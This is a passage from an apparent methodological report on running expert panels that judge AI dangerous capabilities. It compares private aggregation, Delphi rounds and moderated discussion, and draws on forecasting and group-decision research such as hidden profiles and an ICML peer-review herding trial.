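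However, an organiser can limit the effect of wild guesses without showing members each other's estimates. Almaatouq and colleagues compare groups by their ordinary average, but the organiser can use the median or the geometric mean instead. On the Zurich murder question, the ordinary average of the first estimates was more than four times the true figure, while the geometric mean was 12 percent below it. The reanalysis also treats every kind of exchange as concentrating influence to some degree, so it doesn't show whether exchanging numbers or talking works better.

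The same skew matters when choosing what feedback to show. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent. Their ordinary average is 2.3 percent, more than seven times the median. If the organiser reports only the average, four of the five will learn that they are below it and may raise their estimates because of one high one. Showing every estimate lets members see that a single estimate is pulling up the average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that full and averaged feedback improved accuracy by comparable amounts, so showing every estimate seems to sacrifice little accuracy. In the Zurich experiment, the truth also shifted less towards the edge of the range of answers when students saw all the answers.

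### When members share reasons

In most of these experiments, people saw others' estimates but not the reasons for them. Two bodies of evidence suggest that sharing reasons can add something that sharing estimates alone doesn't.

Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, to 5,180 people at a live event. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of the agreed answers from four groups (20 people) was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers.

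A bigger crowd doesn't remove the errors its members share, so beating thousands of people is less impressive than it sounds. But the 20 people who talked did reduce the shared error, which they could hardly have done by just averaging their initial estimates. Someone in a group may have known a related fact, such as the height of another tower, and the rest could check whether the argument made sense. The groups also never heard one another, so a mistake that took over one group couldn't spread to the others. The experiment didn't compare discussion with exchanging numbers in writing, so it can't show how much the arguments contributed.

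A panel of ten could copy the design by splitting into two groups of five that don't communicate. If both reach similar answers through different reasoning, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement within a single group. If one group estimates 10 points and the other 40, the organiser has found a disagreement that a single discussion might have hidden. Becker and colleagues also suggest small groups with overlapping membership to keep any one person from dominating everyone, though the overlap spreads mistakes further as well as information.

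The other evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues described in 2014, the organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in teams, where they could share information and debate their reasons. The teams forecast more accurately. The reanalysis described earlier found that teammates tended to be wrong together somewhat more often than people on different teams. Even so, what teammates learned from each other seems to have improved their accuracy more than the loss of independence reduced it.

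Those teams had advantages that a risk panel lacks. They worked on their questions for months and could update their forecasts as news came in. The questions also resolved, so forecasters got scores and could learn whose arguments deserved attention.

Hearing each other's reasons can mislead members too, particularly on yes-or-no questions. Simoiu and colleagues cite experiments by Koriat in which discussion improved answers when individuals did better than chance and made them worse when individuals did worse than chance. The more common answer has more people to argue for it, whether or not it is right. A panel discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold faces this problem more directly than one discussing how much uplift the model gives.

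### From trivia to unprecedented risks

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers answering questions with known answers. Some of the results probably carry over to experts, but others could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The convergence seen in the experiments should also occur on a real panel, and may well be stronger there. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out the influence of authority, giving the example of a criminologist who could say, "I know the number of victims." Becker and colleagues expect status and group norms to matter more in organisations than among anonymous strangers. A panel of eight is also smaller than most of the experimental groups, so a single dominant member makes up a larger share of it.

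The finding that accurate people revise their estimates less is the least likely to carry over to dangerous capability assessments. On a trivia question about the length of the Swiss-Italian border, someone who has driven it has good reason to be confident in her estimate. But nobody has watched a novice carry out an AI-assisted biological attack, and experts rarely learn how accurate their estimates on such questions were, so their confidence has had little chance to become linked to accuracy. Even on trivia, the tendency appeared in one large experiment but not reliably in the next.

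The truth may also lie outside the range of a panel's first estimates more often than it does on trivia questions. If members share only numbers and settle on a weighted average of them, the result must stay within that range. If the median superforecaster and the median virologist from the wet-lab forecasts had done this, they would have ended somewhere between 16 and 40 percent, but the actual result was 5.2 percent. They would have needed new information to get that low, such as how often beginners fail at similar procedures.

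However, the experiments probably underestimate what experts gain by talking. Twenty strangers with three minutes have little to tell each other about the price of a drawing, whereas a virologist, a laboratory trainer and someone who has spent weeks testing the model each know things that the other two don't. But Da and Huang found that people with private knowledge may leave it out once they have seen what others think. Both points favour asking experts to write down what they know along with their first estimate, before they see anyone else's. No experiment seems to have tested any of this on a panel judging dangerous capabilities.

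### A rule for the organiser

By default, the organiser should collect first-round estimates privately, combine them and stop there. Letting members see each other's estimates reliably narrows the spread, which readers use to judge uncertainty. Exchanging only numbers improved group accuracy by 10 percent in the most favourable large experiment and had no detectable benefit in the next. The organiser should therefore have a specific reason for holding an exchange, and can usually tell whether there is one from the first-round estimates and a few sentences of reasoning from each member.

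| What the first round shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Similar estimates for the same reasons | Stop, because showing the numbers would add confidence but no information |
| Different estimates because members know different facts or read the question differently | Share the facts and reasons, clarify the question, and collect private revised estimates |
| Different estimates, but nobody knows anything the others don't | Stop, and report the full spread |
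| One member whom the others are likely to follow | Exchange reasons in writing and without names, or split the panel into separate groups |
| Every estimate rests on the same source or assumption | Find new evidence or a new member before any exchange |

When more than one row applies, the last takes priority, because people who all rely on the same mistaken assumption will only become surer of it by exchanging estimates.

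The rule changes if the members' individual judgments matter more than the combined one. Suppose three outside reviewers will each advise a different government. Each government depends on one reviewer, so the reviewers should compare estimates after recording their own. Their reports will then agree more than their evidence warrants, so each report should include the reviewer's first estimate to keep readers from treating the three reports as independent confirmation.

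An organiser who has time can test whether exchanging estimates helps a particular panel. The test can reuse the short-term questions suggested earlier for scoring members. Members answer each question privately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The organiser then compares the panel's combined estimates before and after the exchange to see whether they got closer to the truth, since members' own estimates will usually improve anyway. With ten questions, the combined estimate would improve on eight or more about 5 percent of the time by luck alone, so six or seven improvements are not a reason to abandon the default.

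## Running a Delphi study

A Delphi study lets members share facts and arguments in writing, without meeting or learning whose argument they are reading. The method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that began in 1946 by working on defence problems. McKiernan (2007) recounts in *Delphi technique* that the limits of forecasting from past data soon became apparent there. In 1963 two RAND researchers, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, described an early trial in which they had asked experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Nobody could test the answer directly, as is the case in most dangerous capability assessments.

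### The steps and the choices in them

The organiser sends every member the same evidence and questions. Members reply alone, each giving a number, a range around it and a few sentences of reasons. The main choice at this stage is how much to ask. The British Psychological Society's *The Delphi method* treats 30 minutes as a reasonable length for a questionnaire. A questionnaire for a risk model can easily take longer. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts gave four numbers for every combination of a risk factor and a benchmark score. At that rate, a model with ten factors and five scores for each would need 200 numbers from each expert in every round.

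The organiser then removes the names and summarises the replies. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) explains that the summary may contain only a mean or median, or may also include members' confidence and reasons. The choice of what to include matters more than any other in a Delphi study. A member who estimated 40 percent and learns that the median is 15 percent knows that others disagree with her, but not whether they know something she doesn't. If she reads that several colleagues gave low estimates because the novices in the trial had received ready-made materials, she can check this and decide whether it affects her answer.

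Editing the panel's reasons into a summary takes time, and the organiser can introduce a shared error by leaving out an argument, because the other members will not see it. Members should therefore be able to check that the summary states their arguments fairly. If five people made the same argument, the summary should include it only once, because readers would mainly learn from the repetition which side has more supporters.

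In the next round, members see the summary beside their own earlier answer. They either keep that answer or change it and say why. Because they have now seen other people's judgments, only the first-round estimates have procedural independence.

The organiser either fixes the number of rounds in advance or stops when answers barely change from one round to the next. Waiting for agreement is a bad stopping rule. If members are split between 5 and 40 percent and keep their estimates after reading each other's reasons, that split is the panel's result, and more rounds would mostly pressure the minority to give in. Two rounds should be enough for most risk panels, with a third if the second brings out a new fact.

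Panels also lose members with each extra round. The British Psychological Society's guidance recommends keeping the response rate at 70 percent. If 70 percent of the remaining members answered each new round, a panel of 20 would shrink to 14 in the second round and about 10 in the third. These dropouts can be mistaken for agreement. Suppose eight members estimate an uplift of 10 percentage points and two estimate 60, for an average of 20. If those two stop replying, the average falls to 10 although nobody has changed their mind. The organiser should compare rounds only among people who answered both, and publish the first-round estimates of those who left.

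### Its record on accuracy

Rowe and Wright counted the experimental comparisons in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999).

| Compared with | Delphi more accurate | Delphi less accurate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate estimates without feedback | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

They found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

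If Delphi made no difference and each study without a tie were a coin toss, Delphi would win 12 or more of 14 studies about 0.6 percent of the time. It would win five or more of six about 11 percent of the time, so the evidence that Delphi beats a meeting is rather thin. Counting wins also doesn't show how much accuracy improved, and researchers who found no difference may have been less likely to publish.

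Rowe and Wright warn that the laboratory version differs from the original design, with poor control over the panelists' expertise and the feedback they get. They think a Delphi study that followed the original design might do better. The *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, notes that validation studies are few and often don't describe the relevant conditions.

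RAND's later experiments also favoured the method. Face-to-face discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. The average first-round error also rose linearly with the spread of the answers. A wide spread is therefore a useful warning, but a narrow one is less reassuring if the panel's members share a mistaken prior.

This record looks better than that of the experiments in the previous section, where exchanging numbers brought no reliable benefit. But those experiments used thousands of people. Bolger and colleagues describe two older Delphi experiments on panel size, one with at most seven groups in each condition and the other with a single group of each size. The larger experiments deserve more weight on whether exchanging numbers alone helps. The best argument for a second Delphi round is that members will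 read reasons they hadn't thought of.

### Who changes their mind

The usual explanation for Delphi's gains is that less informed members move more than well-informed ones. A little algebra shows what this does. Suppose a share h of the panel holds firm at an average estimate of H. The rest start at an average of S, and each moves a fraction w of the way towards the panel's average. That average is hH + (1 − h)S, which is h(H − S) away from S. The movers make up 1 − h of the panel, so

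shift in the panel's average = w × h × (1 − h) × (H − S).

The average always shifts towards the people who hold firm. Suppose four of a panel's ten members stay at 10 points and the other six start at 35, for an average of 25. If the six move halfway towards the latest average in each round, the panel's average falls to 22, then 19.6, then 17.7. Each of these rounds brings the average closer to the true figure if that figure is 12, but further from it if it is 30. With enough rounds, the average would approach 10, the estimate of the four who held firm.

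Delphi depends on the stubborn members being the well-informed ones, and they may not be. In a Delphi study of farm and forestry policy, members who represented interest groups held to their opinions more persistently than other members. On an AI panel, the people who hold firm might be those whose employers care most about the verdict.

Sharing reasons may help the right people change their judgments. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, Rowe and Wright had groups forecast economic and political events with no feedback, with statistics, or with reasons. People who read reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* reports that a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, found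 that feedback of either statistics or arguments worked better than none.

A newer and larger experiment is less encouraging. Bolger and colleagues had 252 people answer ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events, giving a reason and a confidence level for each answer. Participants then read 6 to 18 answers with reasons, collected earlier from a separate group, and could revise their own. Two-thirds of the answers shown always disagreed with the participant's own. At most, people changed just over one answer in ten. Changes for the better were about as common as changes for the worse, and neither the size of the simulated panel nor the variety of its arguments affected accuracy. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed more answers, but those who started out less confident did not.

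The last result counts against the theory that people who know less are less sure and so change their answers more. But the design put Delphi at a disadvantage. On eight of the ten questions most participants were right at the start, so on a real panel the majority would usually have moved people towards the correct answer. In the experiment, the majority always disagreed with the participant, whatever they had answered. The experiment therefore tested whether people could tell good arguments from bad ones while outnumbered, and on balance they couldn't. The arguments came from other online participants, and people who can answer only yes or no can't move part of the way. Specialists who exchange evidence about a laboratory procedure and answer in percentages may do better.

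On real panels people change their answers much more often. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* analysed 1,846 pairs of answers from 55 people, whose panels also held an online discussion between rounds. People changed 47 percent of their answers, moving 28 percent of all answers towards the group's median and 19 percent away from it. Some of the movement towards the median would have happened without feedback, because someone whose first answer was unusually high by chance will probably give a lower one when asked again.

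Fish (2020) looked at the reasons people gave for changing scores in three Delphi surveys. The most common reason was having had time to reflect, with 482 mentions. Thinking about the question from someone else's point of view came second with 424, of which 291 referred to seeing other participants' scores. An organiser can get the benefit of reflection more easily by asking members the same question again a few days later, before showing them anything. The organiser can then also see how much members change their answers without outside influence, and judge the effect of the feedback against that.

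### Majority pressure without names

Even when names are hidden, panelists can see which view is more popular. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that Delphi panelists may still feel pressure towards consensus, either because they want to fit in or because they take the majority's view as evidence that it is right. They also warn that a panelist's stated confidence may signal status instead of expertise, which is a reason to leave confidence out of the summary. In the multiple-choice experiment reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people who saw only a summary of the group's answers still influenced one another substantially.

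A simple change to the order of feedback would reduce this pressure. The organiser can first circulate the arguments, without any numbers or any sign of how many people made each one, and then collect revised estimates. Members see the distribution of estimates only when the study is over. This prevents them from learning from the numbers during the study, but they would probably have learned little.

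In 1975 Harold Sackman made the best-known attack on the Delphi method. He argued that Delphi studies ignored the normal standards for designing questionnaires and choosing samples, that nobody checked the experts' expertise, and that anonymity let experts give snap answers without having to account for them. He also thought much of the consensus came from feedback that pressured experts to agree. Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses. Defenders replied that Sackman had judged the method by its worst applications, and that people use it when no better evidence exists.

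Both replies are fair, but neither addresses the complaint about consensus. The experiments that Rowe and Wright later counted suggest that Delphi can improve accuracy, which one wouldn't expect from Sackman's critique, but they don't show that a panel's agreement means it is right. Sackman's other complaints are a useful checklist for any Delphi study, and the largest recent study on AI does well on some of them.

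### What 272 experts said about AI risk

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a three-round Delphi study on 24 kinds of AI risk, conducted from September to November 2025 and published in June 2026. The researchers recruited through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, an open self-nomination form, and professional networks. Of the 826 people they reached by direct invitation or colleague nomination, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, but 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked for frontier AI companies, so few participants are likely to have seen unreleased models.

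Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, where catastrophic meant something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming the world carries on as it is now and once assuming "pragmatic" countermeasures. They also answered questions about who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

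Between rounds, members saw charts of everyone's answers, the written comments without names, and summaries of those comments. One example of this feedback, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, has an AI-generated summary at the top and a link to the 12 full comments. Members who read only the summary all relied on the same model's account of the debate. The form was also pre-filled with each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

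All three rounds were completed by 214 people, or 79 percent. That is a good rate for a long survey, but the 58 who left may have had different views. Some of those who stayed changed their minds. After reading other comments, one expert raised the education sector's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly". Others wrote that they stood by ratings outside the consensus. But the main results give only the final figures, not the first-round ones, so readers can't tell how much the panel's estimates changed or whether the feedback caused the change.

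The definition of consensus applied only to vulnerability and responsibility, which experts rated from 1 to 5. At least 90 percent of the ratings had to fall within one point of the median. More than 60 percent also had to fall exactly on the median according to the study's methods section, or more than 50 percent according to its supplement. The researchers set no consensus threshold for the chance of a catastrophe and reported averages instead. They add that experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level.

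The study's most quoted result is therefore an average of widely differing answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as now. The average was about 22 percent for "dangerous capabilities", falling to 12 percent with countermeasures, and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.1 to 27.5. That interval accounts for chance variation in which experts took part, but not for errors they shared. If the experts' errors correlated at 0.3, all 272 would be equivalent to 3.3 independent judges.

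The experts may share a bias towards high estimates. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and may be most worried about their own subject. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Nobody can check most of these estimates before 2030, and some may be impossible to check even after that.

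The study is useful for comparing broad worries and showing where experts disagree, but it can't establish whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold. Its "dangerous capabilities" category includes deception, weapons development, persuasion and cyber offence. One participant who rated it had in mind casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, while another wrote about specialised biology models. An average of their answers is little help in judging whether a new chatbot could help a novice make a known pathogen. The panel's 22 percent figure is therefore not a reason to adjust an estimate of a particular model's uplift.

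### When Delphi fits a capability decision

Delphi is slow because everyone has to wait for everyone else. The cybersecurity study reports that two rounds take "weeks or months" of highly skilled people's time. Publication can add more than a year. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) consulted 29 European experts on AI policy in two rounds in mid-2024 and appeared in December 2025.

An ordinary Delphi study takes three or four months, and new models arrive faster than that. Anthropic gave its verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and on its successor in November, so a study that began with the first model would have finished after the second was out. Running the rounds with language models, as Lorenz and Fritz did, takes minutes but introduces the models' correlated errors.

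Delphi studies are better suited to the time between releases and to questions whose answers change slowly. A panel could estimate how many groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon, how often trained people fail at each step of making one, or which step stops most attackers. It could also estimate how much the yearly risk of an attack would rise if a model enabled 20 of 100 novices to finish a laboratory task that 5 could finish without it. After the trial of a new model, the developer can look up the relevant estimate instead of assembling a panel under deadline. The estimates need an expiry date because new safeguards or a new kind of AI tool could make their assumptions obsolete.

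A short version can still help with a verdict on one model, if the organiser limits it to three or four questions. Members could take two days to give estimates and reasons, the organiser could write the summary in a day, and members could then have two more days to revise. With ten members and half an hour per questionnaire, the two rounds take ten hours of expert time, plus time to read the evidence. The organiser has to book everyone beforehand, because one late reply delays the summary.

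Like any exchange, sharing the first-round reasons is worthwhile only if they contain something that other members didn't know. Delphi is a poor way to clear up a misunderstanding. A member who needs to know whether the safeguards were on during a test may wait days for the next summary, even though a colleague could answer in a minute.

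## Running a structured discussion

A structured discussion is a moderated exchange held after private first estimates and followed by private revised ones. Members can clear up misunderstandings on the spot, but rank, speaking order and early agreement can again influence their judgments. It also takes more time. If ten members each spend half an hour on a first questionnaire, two hours in a meeting and half an hour revising, the panel uses 30 hours of expert time, three times as much as the short Delphi study described above. Before choosing to hold a meeting, an organiser should know what it can do that averaging separate estimates can't.

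### What an average leaves out

Suppose three people must judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Seven facts suggest that it has, and four suggest that it hasn't. All three people know the four, because they are in the developer's report, but the seven are divided among them. One person discovered three while testing the model, and the other two know two each. Stasser and Titus (1985) used the same numbers to explain how the distribution of information can mislead a group.

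If yes and no start out equally likely and each fact doubles the odds of the answer it supports, the members should report these probabilities.

| | Facts for yes | Facts for no | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Second member | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| Third member | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| Average of the three | | | 24% |
| Someone who knew all the facts | 7 | 4 | 89% |

Each member has reasoned correctly from what she knows, but no weighted average of their estimates can exceed 33 percent. Multiplying their odds together, as if the three estimates were independent evidence, is even less accurate. It counts the four shared facts three times and puts the probability of yes at 3 percent. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom version, in which three people all know the same two incriminating facts and each knows a different exonerating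 one. Each would say "guilty", and any method of combining their verdicts would give the same result. If they shared their evidence, they would find three facts against guilt and two for it.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Only an exchange of facts can reveal the right answer, whether in writing or aloud.

### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

The three members may meet and still not share the facts scattered among them. In the line of experiments that Stasser and Titus began, groups mostly discuss information that every member already had.

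Group discussion favors facts that many members already know, partly because of chance. Suppose each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one person knows will come up 30 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a fact that three people know (1 − 0.7³) and 97 percent for one that ten people know. Adding members who have read the same briefing therefore makes its contents more likely to come up, but doesn't make a tester more likely to mention a result that only she knows. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, groups also repeat shared arguments more often, so a listener who judges a point by how often she hears it will give the briefing too much weight.

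Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of these studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split up this way than when every member had all of it. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on shared information.

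That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that members should avoid discussion. The comparison is with groups whose members all had the full information from the start, which no real panel can arrange. In a hidden profile most people start out preferring the wrong option, so a vote without discussion would nearly always fail. The experimenters also designed these problems to mislead, and it is hard to say how often a real panel faces one. A panel on dangerous capabilities may face them fairly often if the organiser has deliberately given members different evidence to keep them from making the same errors.

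Senior business executives showed the same habit as students given artificial fact sheets. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons had the executives search for information themselves and then choose a job candidate. The executives mentioned facts most often when everyone had found them, less often when only some had, and least often when only one person had.

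The most useful result for a moderator comes from *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998). Groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All members received the same half of the information, and the experimenters divided the other half among them. The groups talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed measurably affected the quality of their decisions. Many panels would likewise spend most of a meeting on information that every member already has.

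### How the IDEA protocol works

The best-known procedure for a structured discussion is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Hanea and colleagues described in 2017. Murray and colleagues recommend a version of it for AI risk.

Members first study the evidence alone and give four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. When asked for a range at a fixed confidence level, such as 90 percent, many people give one that is too narrow. Having members choose the range first and then state their confidence in it is meant to reduce this overconfidence.

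Because members choose their own confidence levels, their ranges aren't directly comparable. Suppose one member estimates an uplift of 20 percentage points, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60 percent confidence. To compare her range with those of colleagues who chose 90 percent, the organiser can stretch each side of it by 90/60, which gives 5 to 50. The conversion is rough, but without it she would look more certain than a colleague who gave 8 to 45 with 90 percent confidence, when she is less certain.

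The members then meet, compare estimates and question one another's reasons. The moderator tries to find out why the estimates differ, and the members don't have to agree. Afterwards each member revises her estimates alone, and the organiser combines the results mathematically. Murray and colleagues also give domain experts some forecasting training and a few practice questions, because a malware expert, for example, may have little experience of estimating probabilities.

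Testing whether discussion helps requires questions whose answers can be checked. In a 2018 trial, Hemming and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups use the protocol to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. Pooled group judgments almost always beat individual ones. The discussion and second round improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. The gain in group judgments matters more here, though some of it may have come from people simply reconsidering their estimates, as Fish found with Delphi participants. The trial is encouraging evidence about the procedure, but weaker evidence of how accurate a panel on weapons uplift would be.

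The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) starts similarly, with private judgments and then a facilitated discussion, but it ends with one probability distribution that the whole group accepts. Members try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so they can accept the distribution without claiming to have changed their own minds. A single distribution is easy to use in a risk model, but it hides how much the members still disagree, and whoever argued most persuasively may have shaped it. For a threshold decision, where one well-founded dissent can matter, IDEA's separate final estimates seem better. An organiser who uses SHELF should publish the private judgments alongside the agreed distribution.

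### A panel on ransomware

The fullest example of the protocol on an AI question is the ransomware study in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how increasingly capable AI would help criminal gangs extort money from small businesses. Each expert estimated alone, then joined an online workshop led by superforecasters, then estimated alone again.

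The workshop discussion brought out facts that an average of the experts' estimates can't convey. When the group discussed the number of gangs, one participant pointed out that the hardest barrier for a newcomer is being accepted by an established ransomware group, which a better coding assistant doesn't remove. These groups choose their affiliates, and one of them, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with freely available old ransomware code. Some members doubted this, because a gang without a known name has trouble making its threats credible. Two experts might give very different estimates of the number of attackers only because one had never heard of the deposit.

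Members disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about the probability that a given step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the widening means that members agreed least about the most capable AI, which is the kind a panel assessing a frontier model has to judge.

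The researchers checked whether experts were less certain, and so gave wider ranges, when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, they correlated the width of the range with the distance from the average across all the questions. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did.

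The researchers suggest that experts with low scores may be over- or underconfident. That follows if everyone has the same information, as their measure assumes. But in a hidden profile, where experts hold different information, the person with an unusual estimate and a narrow range may know something the others don't. A moderator can't tell her from a stubborn colleague by the numbers alone, but can by asking what her estimate is based on.

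Lorenz and Fritz later reanalysed the panel's estimates. Their measure of the spread among members fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 before the workshop to 0.55 after it. The members therefore kept most of their disagreement, as one would hope from a procedure that doesn't ask for consensus. On the same measure, the spread among Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, fell by about three-fifths.

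It is harder to tell why the experts changed their estimates. Fewer than 1 percent of their written reasons across both rounds mentioned the group's average or the feedback, and they left 13 percent of the reason boxes blank. An expert who lowered her estimate because of the bitcoin deposit may have left the same record as one who lowered hers because it was the highest in the group. Requiring a reason for every changed number, as in a Delphi study, would avoid this ambiguity.

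Odd answers are also worth checking. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which would mean that AI made the attackers less effective. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Either expert might have had a reason, but asking before the meeting is quicker than guessing afterwards.

### Does the first speaker sway the outcome?

Private first estimates are supposed to protect members from being swayed by whoever opens the discussion. The best test of this is *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023), which studied 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. Every reviewer had already filed a written review with a score from 1 to 6. For about half the papers, chosen at random, the organisers asked the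 most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and then asked the least favourable one to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

| | Favourable reviewer asked to open | Unfavourable reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Most favourable reviewer did open | 53% | 9% |
| Least favourable reviewer did open | 15% | 59% |
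| Opener's average first score | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in average score, all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

If the opener swayed the group, papers with a favourable opener should have done better. They did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.104; 95 percent confidence interval from 8 points worse to 1 point better). Not everyone did as the organisers asked, which dilutes any effect. The request changed whether the most favourable reviewer opened on about 44 percent of papers, so a 1-point advantage overall would correspond to roughly 2 points on those papers, which is still a small effect.

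Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in a preprint of the same trial, repeated the analysis on 937 papers with sharper disagreement and no overlap among the reviewers they had approached. The difference, 21 against 26 percent, was again in the unexpected direction and again not statistically significant. They mention one possible explanation, though the evidence for it is too weak to act on. Openers moved their scores a little towards the group's average, and a critic who has become less negative may send a more encouraging signal than an enthusiast who has become less positive.

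The trial can't show whether the written reviews explain its result, because every reviewer had filed one and there was no comparison group without them. The preprint suggests that reviewers may have been anchored to opinions they had already formed, but other features of the setting may also have helped. Reviewers typed their comments, couldn't see one another's names, and exchanged only about four messages per paper. A well-known virologist who speaks first in a live meeting may have more influence, as the UAI trial on hiding names suggests.

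Earlier experiments did find that the first speaker matters. In one from 1987, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' own earlier opinions did. But the first speakers in that experiment volunteered, and a person who volunteers to go first may also be more forceful for the rest of the meeting. A 1992 experiment by Weisband found that first speakers picked at random had much less influence than volunteers, though everyone knew the choice was random and may have discounted what the first speaker said.

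Committing first can also have a drawback. *Quality of group decisions by board members* notes that groups tend to stay with whatever option most members preferred before discussion. In a hidden profile that option is wrong, and members who have already written it down may find it harder to abandon. The ICML scores fit this pattern only loosely. Reviewers' scores moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling by about a fifth, while the overall average hardly changed, though rises on some papers could have cancelled falls on others.

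Keeping first-round estimates private probably makes them easier to change. ICML reviewers could read one another's reviews, so changing a score meant abandoning a position that colleagues had seen. If only the organiser knows a panel member's first estimate, the member can drop it without embarrassment. The organiser should therefore show first-round estimates without names, or describe only the disagreement that the meeting needs to resolve.

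### What the moderator decides

The moderator should choose who opens instead of waiting for a volunteer. If the opener's verdict matters as little as it did at ICML, the moderator can pick the person who knows facts the others don't. On the three-member panel above, that is the member who tested the model. She should begin with what she observed, such as which steps the model got wrong, without giving her estimate. If the others are likely to follow a senior member's view, that member should speak late.

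Most of the work of finding unshared facts can be done in the days before the meeting. Each member can send the organiser her estimate and a short list of the facts that moved it most. The organiser then puts the facts that appear on only one list at the top of the agenda. Under the earlier assumption, a fact that only one person knows has a 30 percent chance of coming up by itself, but it is certain to come up if it is on the agenda. The lists also help members remember what they know, which is one of the aids to sharing in *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog post that summarises a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues.

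The same post advises telling the group what each lower-status member is an expert in, because people with higher status share information more readily. The organiser can do this and still keep estimates anonymous. Members need to know that the claim about how often novices contaminate their samples comes from someone who trains novices, but not what probability she wrote down. A member who fears that a fact will upset her employer can ask the moderator to present it for her.

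During the meeting, the moderator can keep a visible list and enter each fact once, however many people raise it. When someone repeats a point from the briefing, the moderator can point to the list and ask for something that isn't on it. Open disagreement also helps bring out unshared facts, according to the post, so the moderator shouldn't try to settle it too soon. At the drug committees, members who had to vote without hearing other votes held more varied discussions, which is another reason to announce at the start that a private second round will follow.

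Some disagreements are only about the scale, as when two members agree on what the model did but differ on whether to call it "moderate" uplift. One study of grant review panels, which Stelmakh and colleagues cite, found that discussion of how to use the scoring scale was a major reason different panels reached different results. The organiser can define the scale in the questionnaire, with an example for each level, so that the group doesn't invent its own definition during the meeting.

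As in a Delphi study, agreement is a poor reason to end the discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues review several studies in which separate groups discussed the same material. Discussion increased agreement within each group but not between groups, where it often fell. If discussion had led people to the right answer, the groups should have converged too. A moderator who ends the meeting once everyone agrees may therefore record a conclusion that another group would not have reached.

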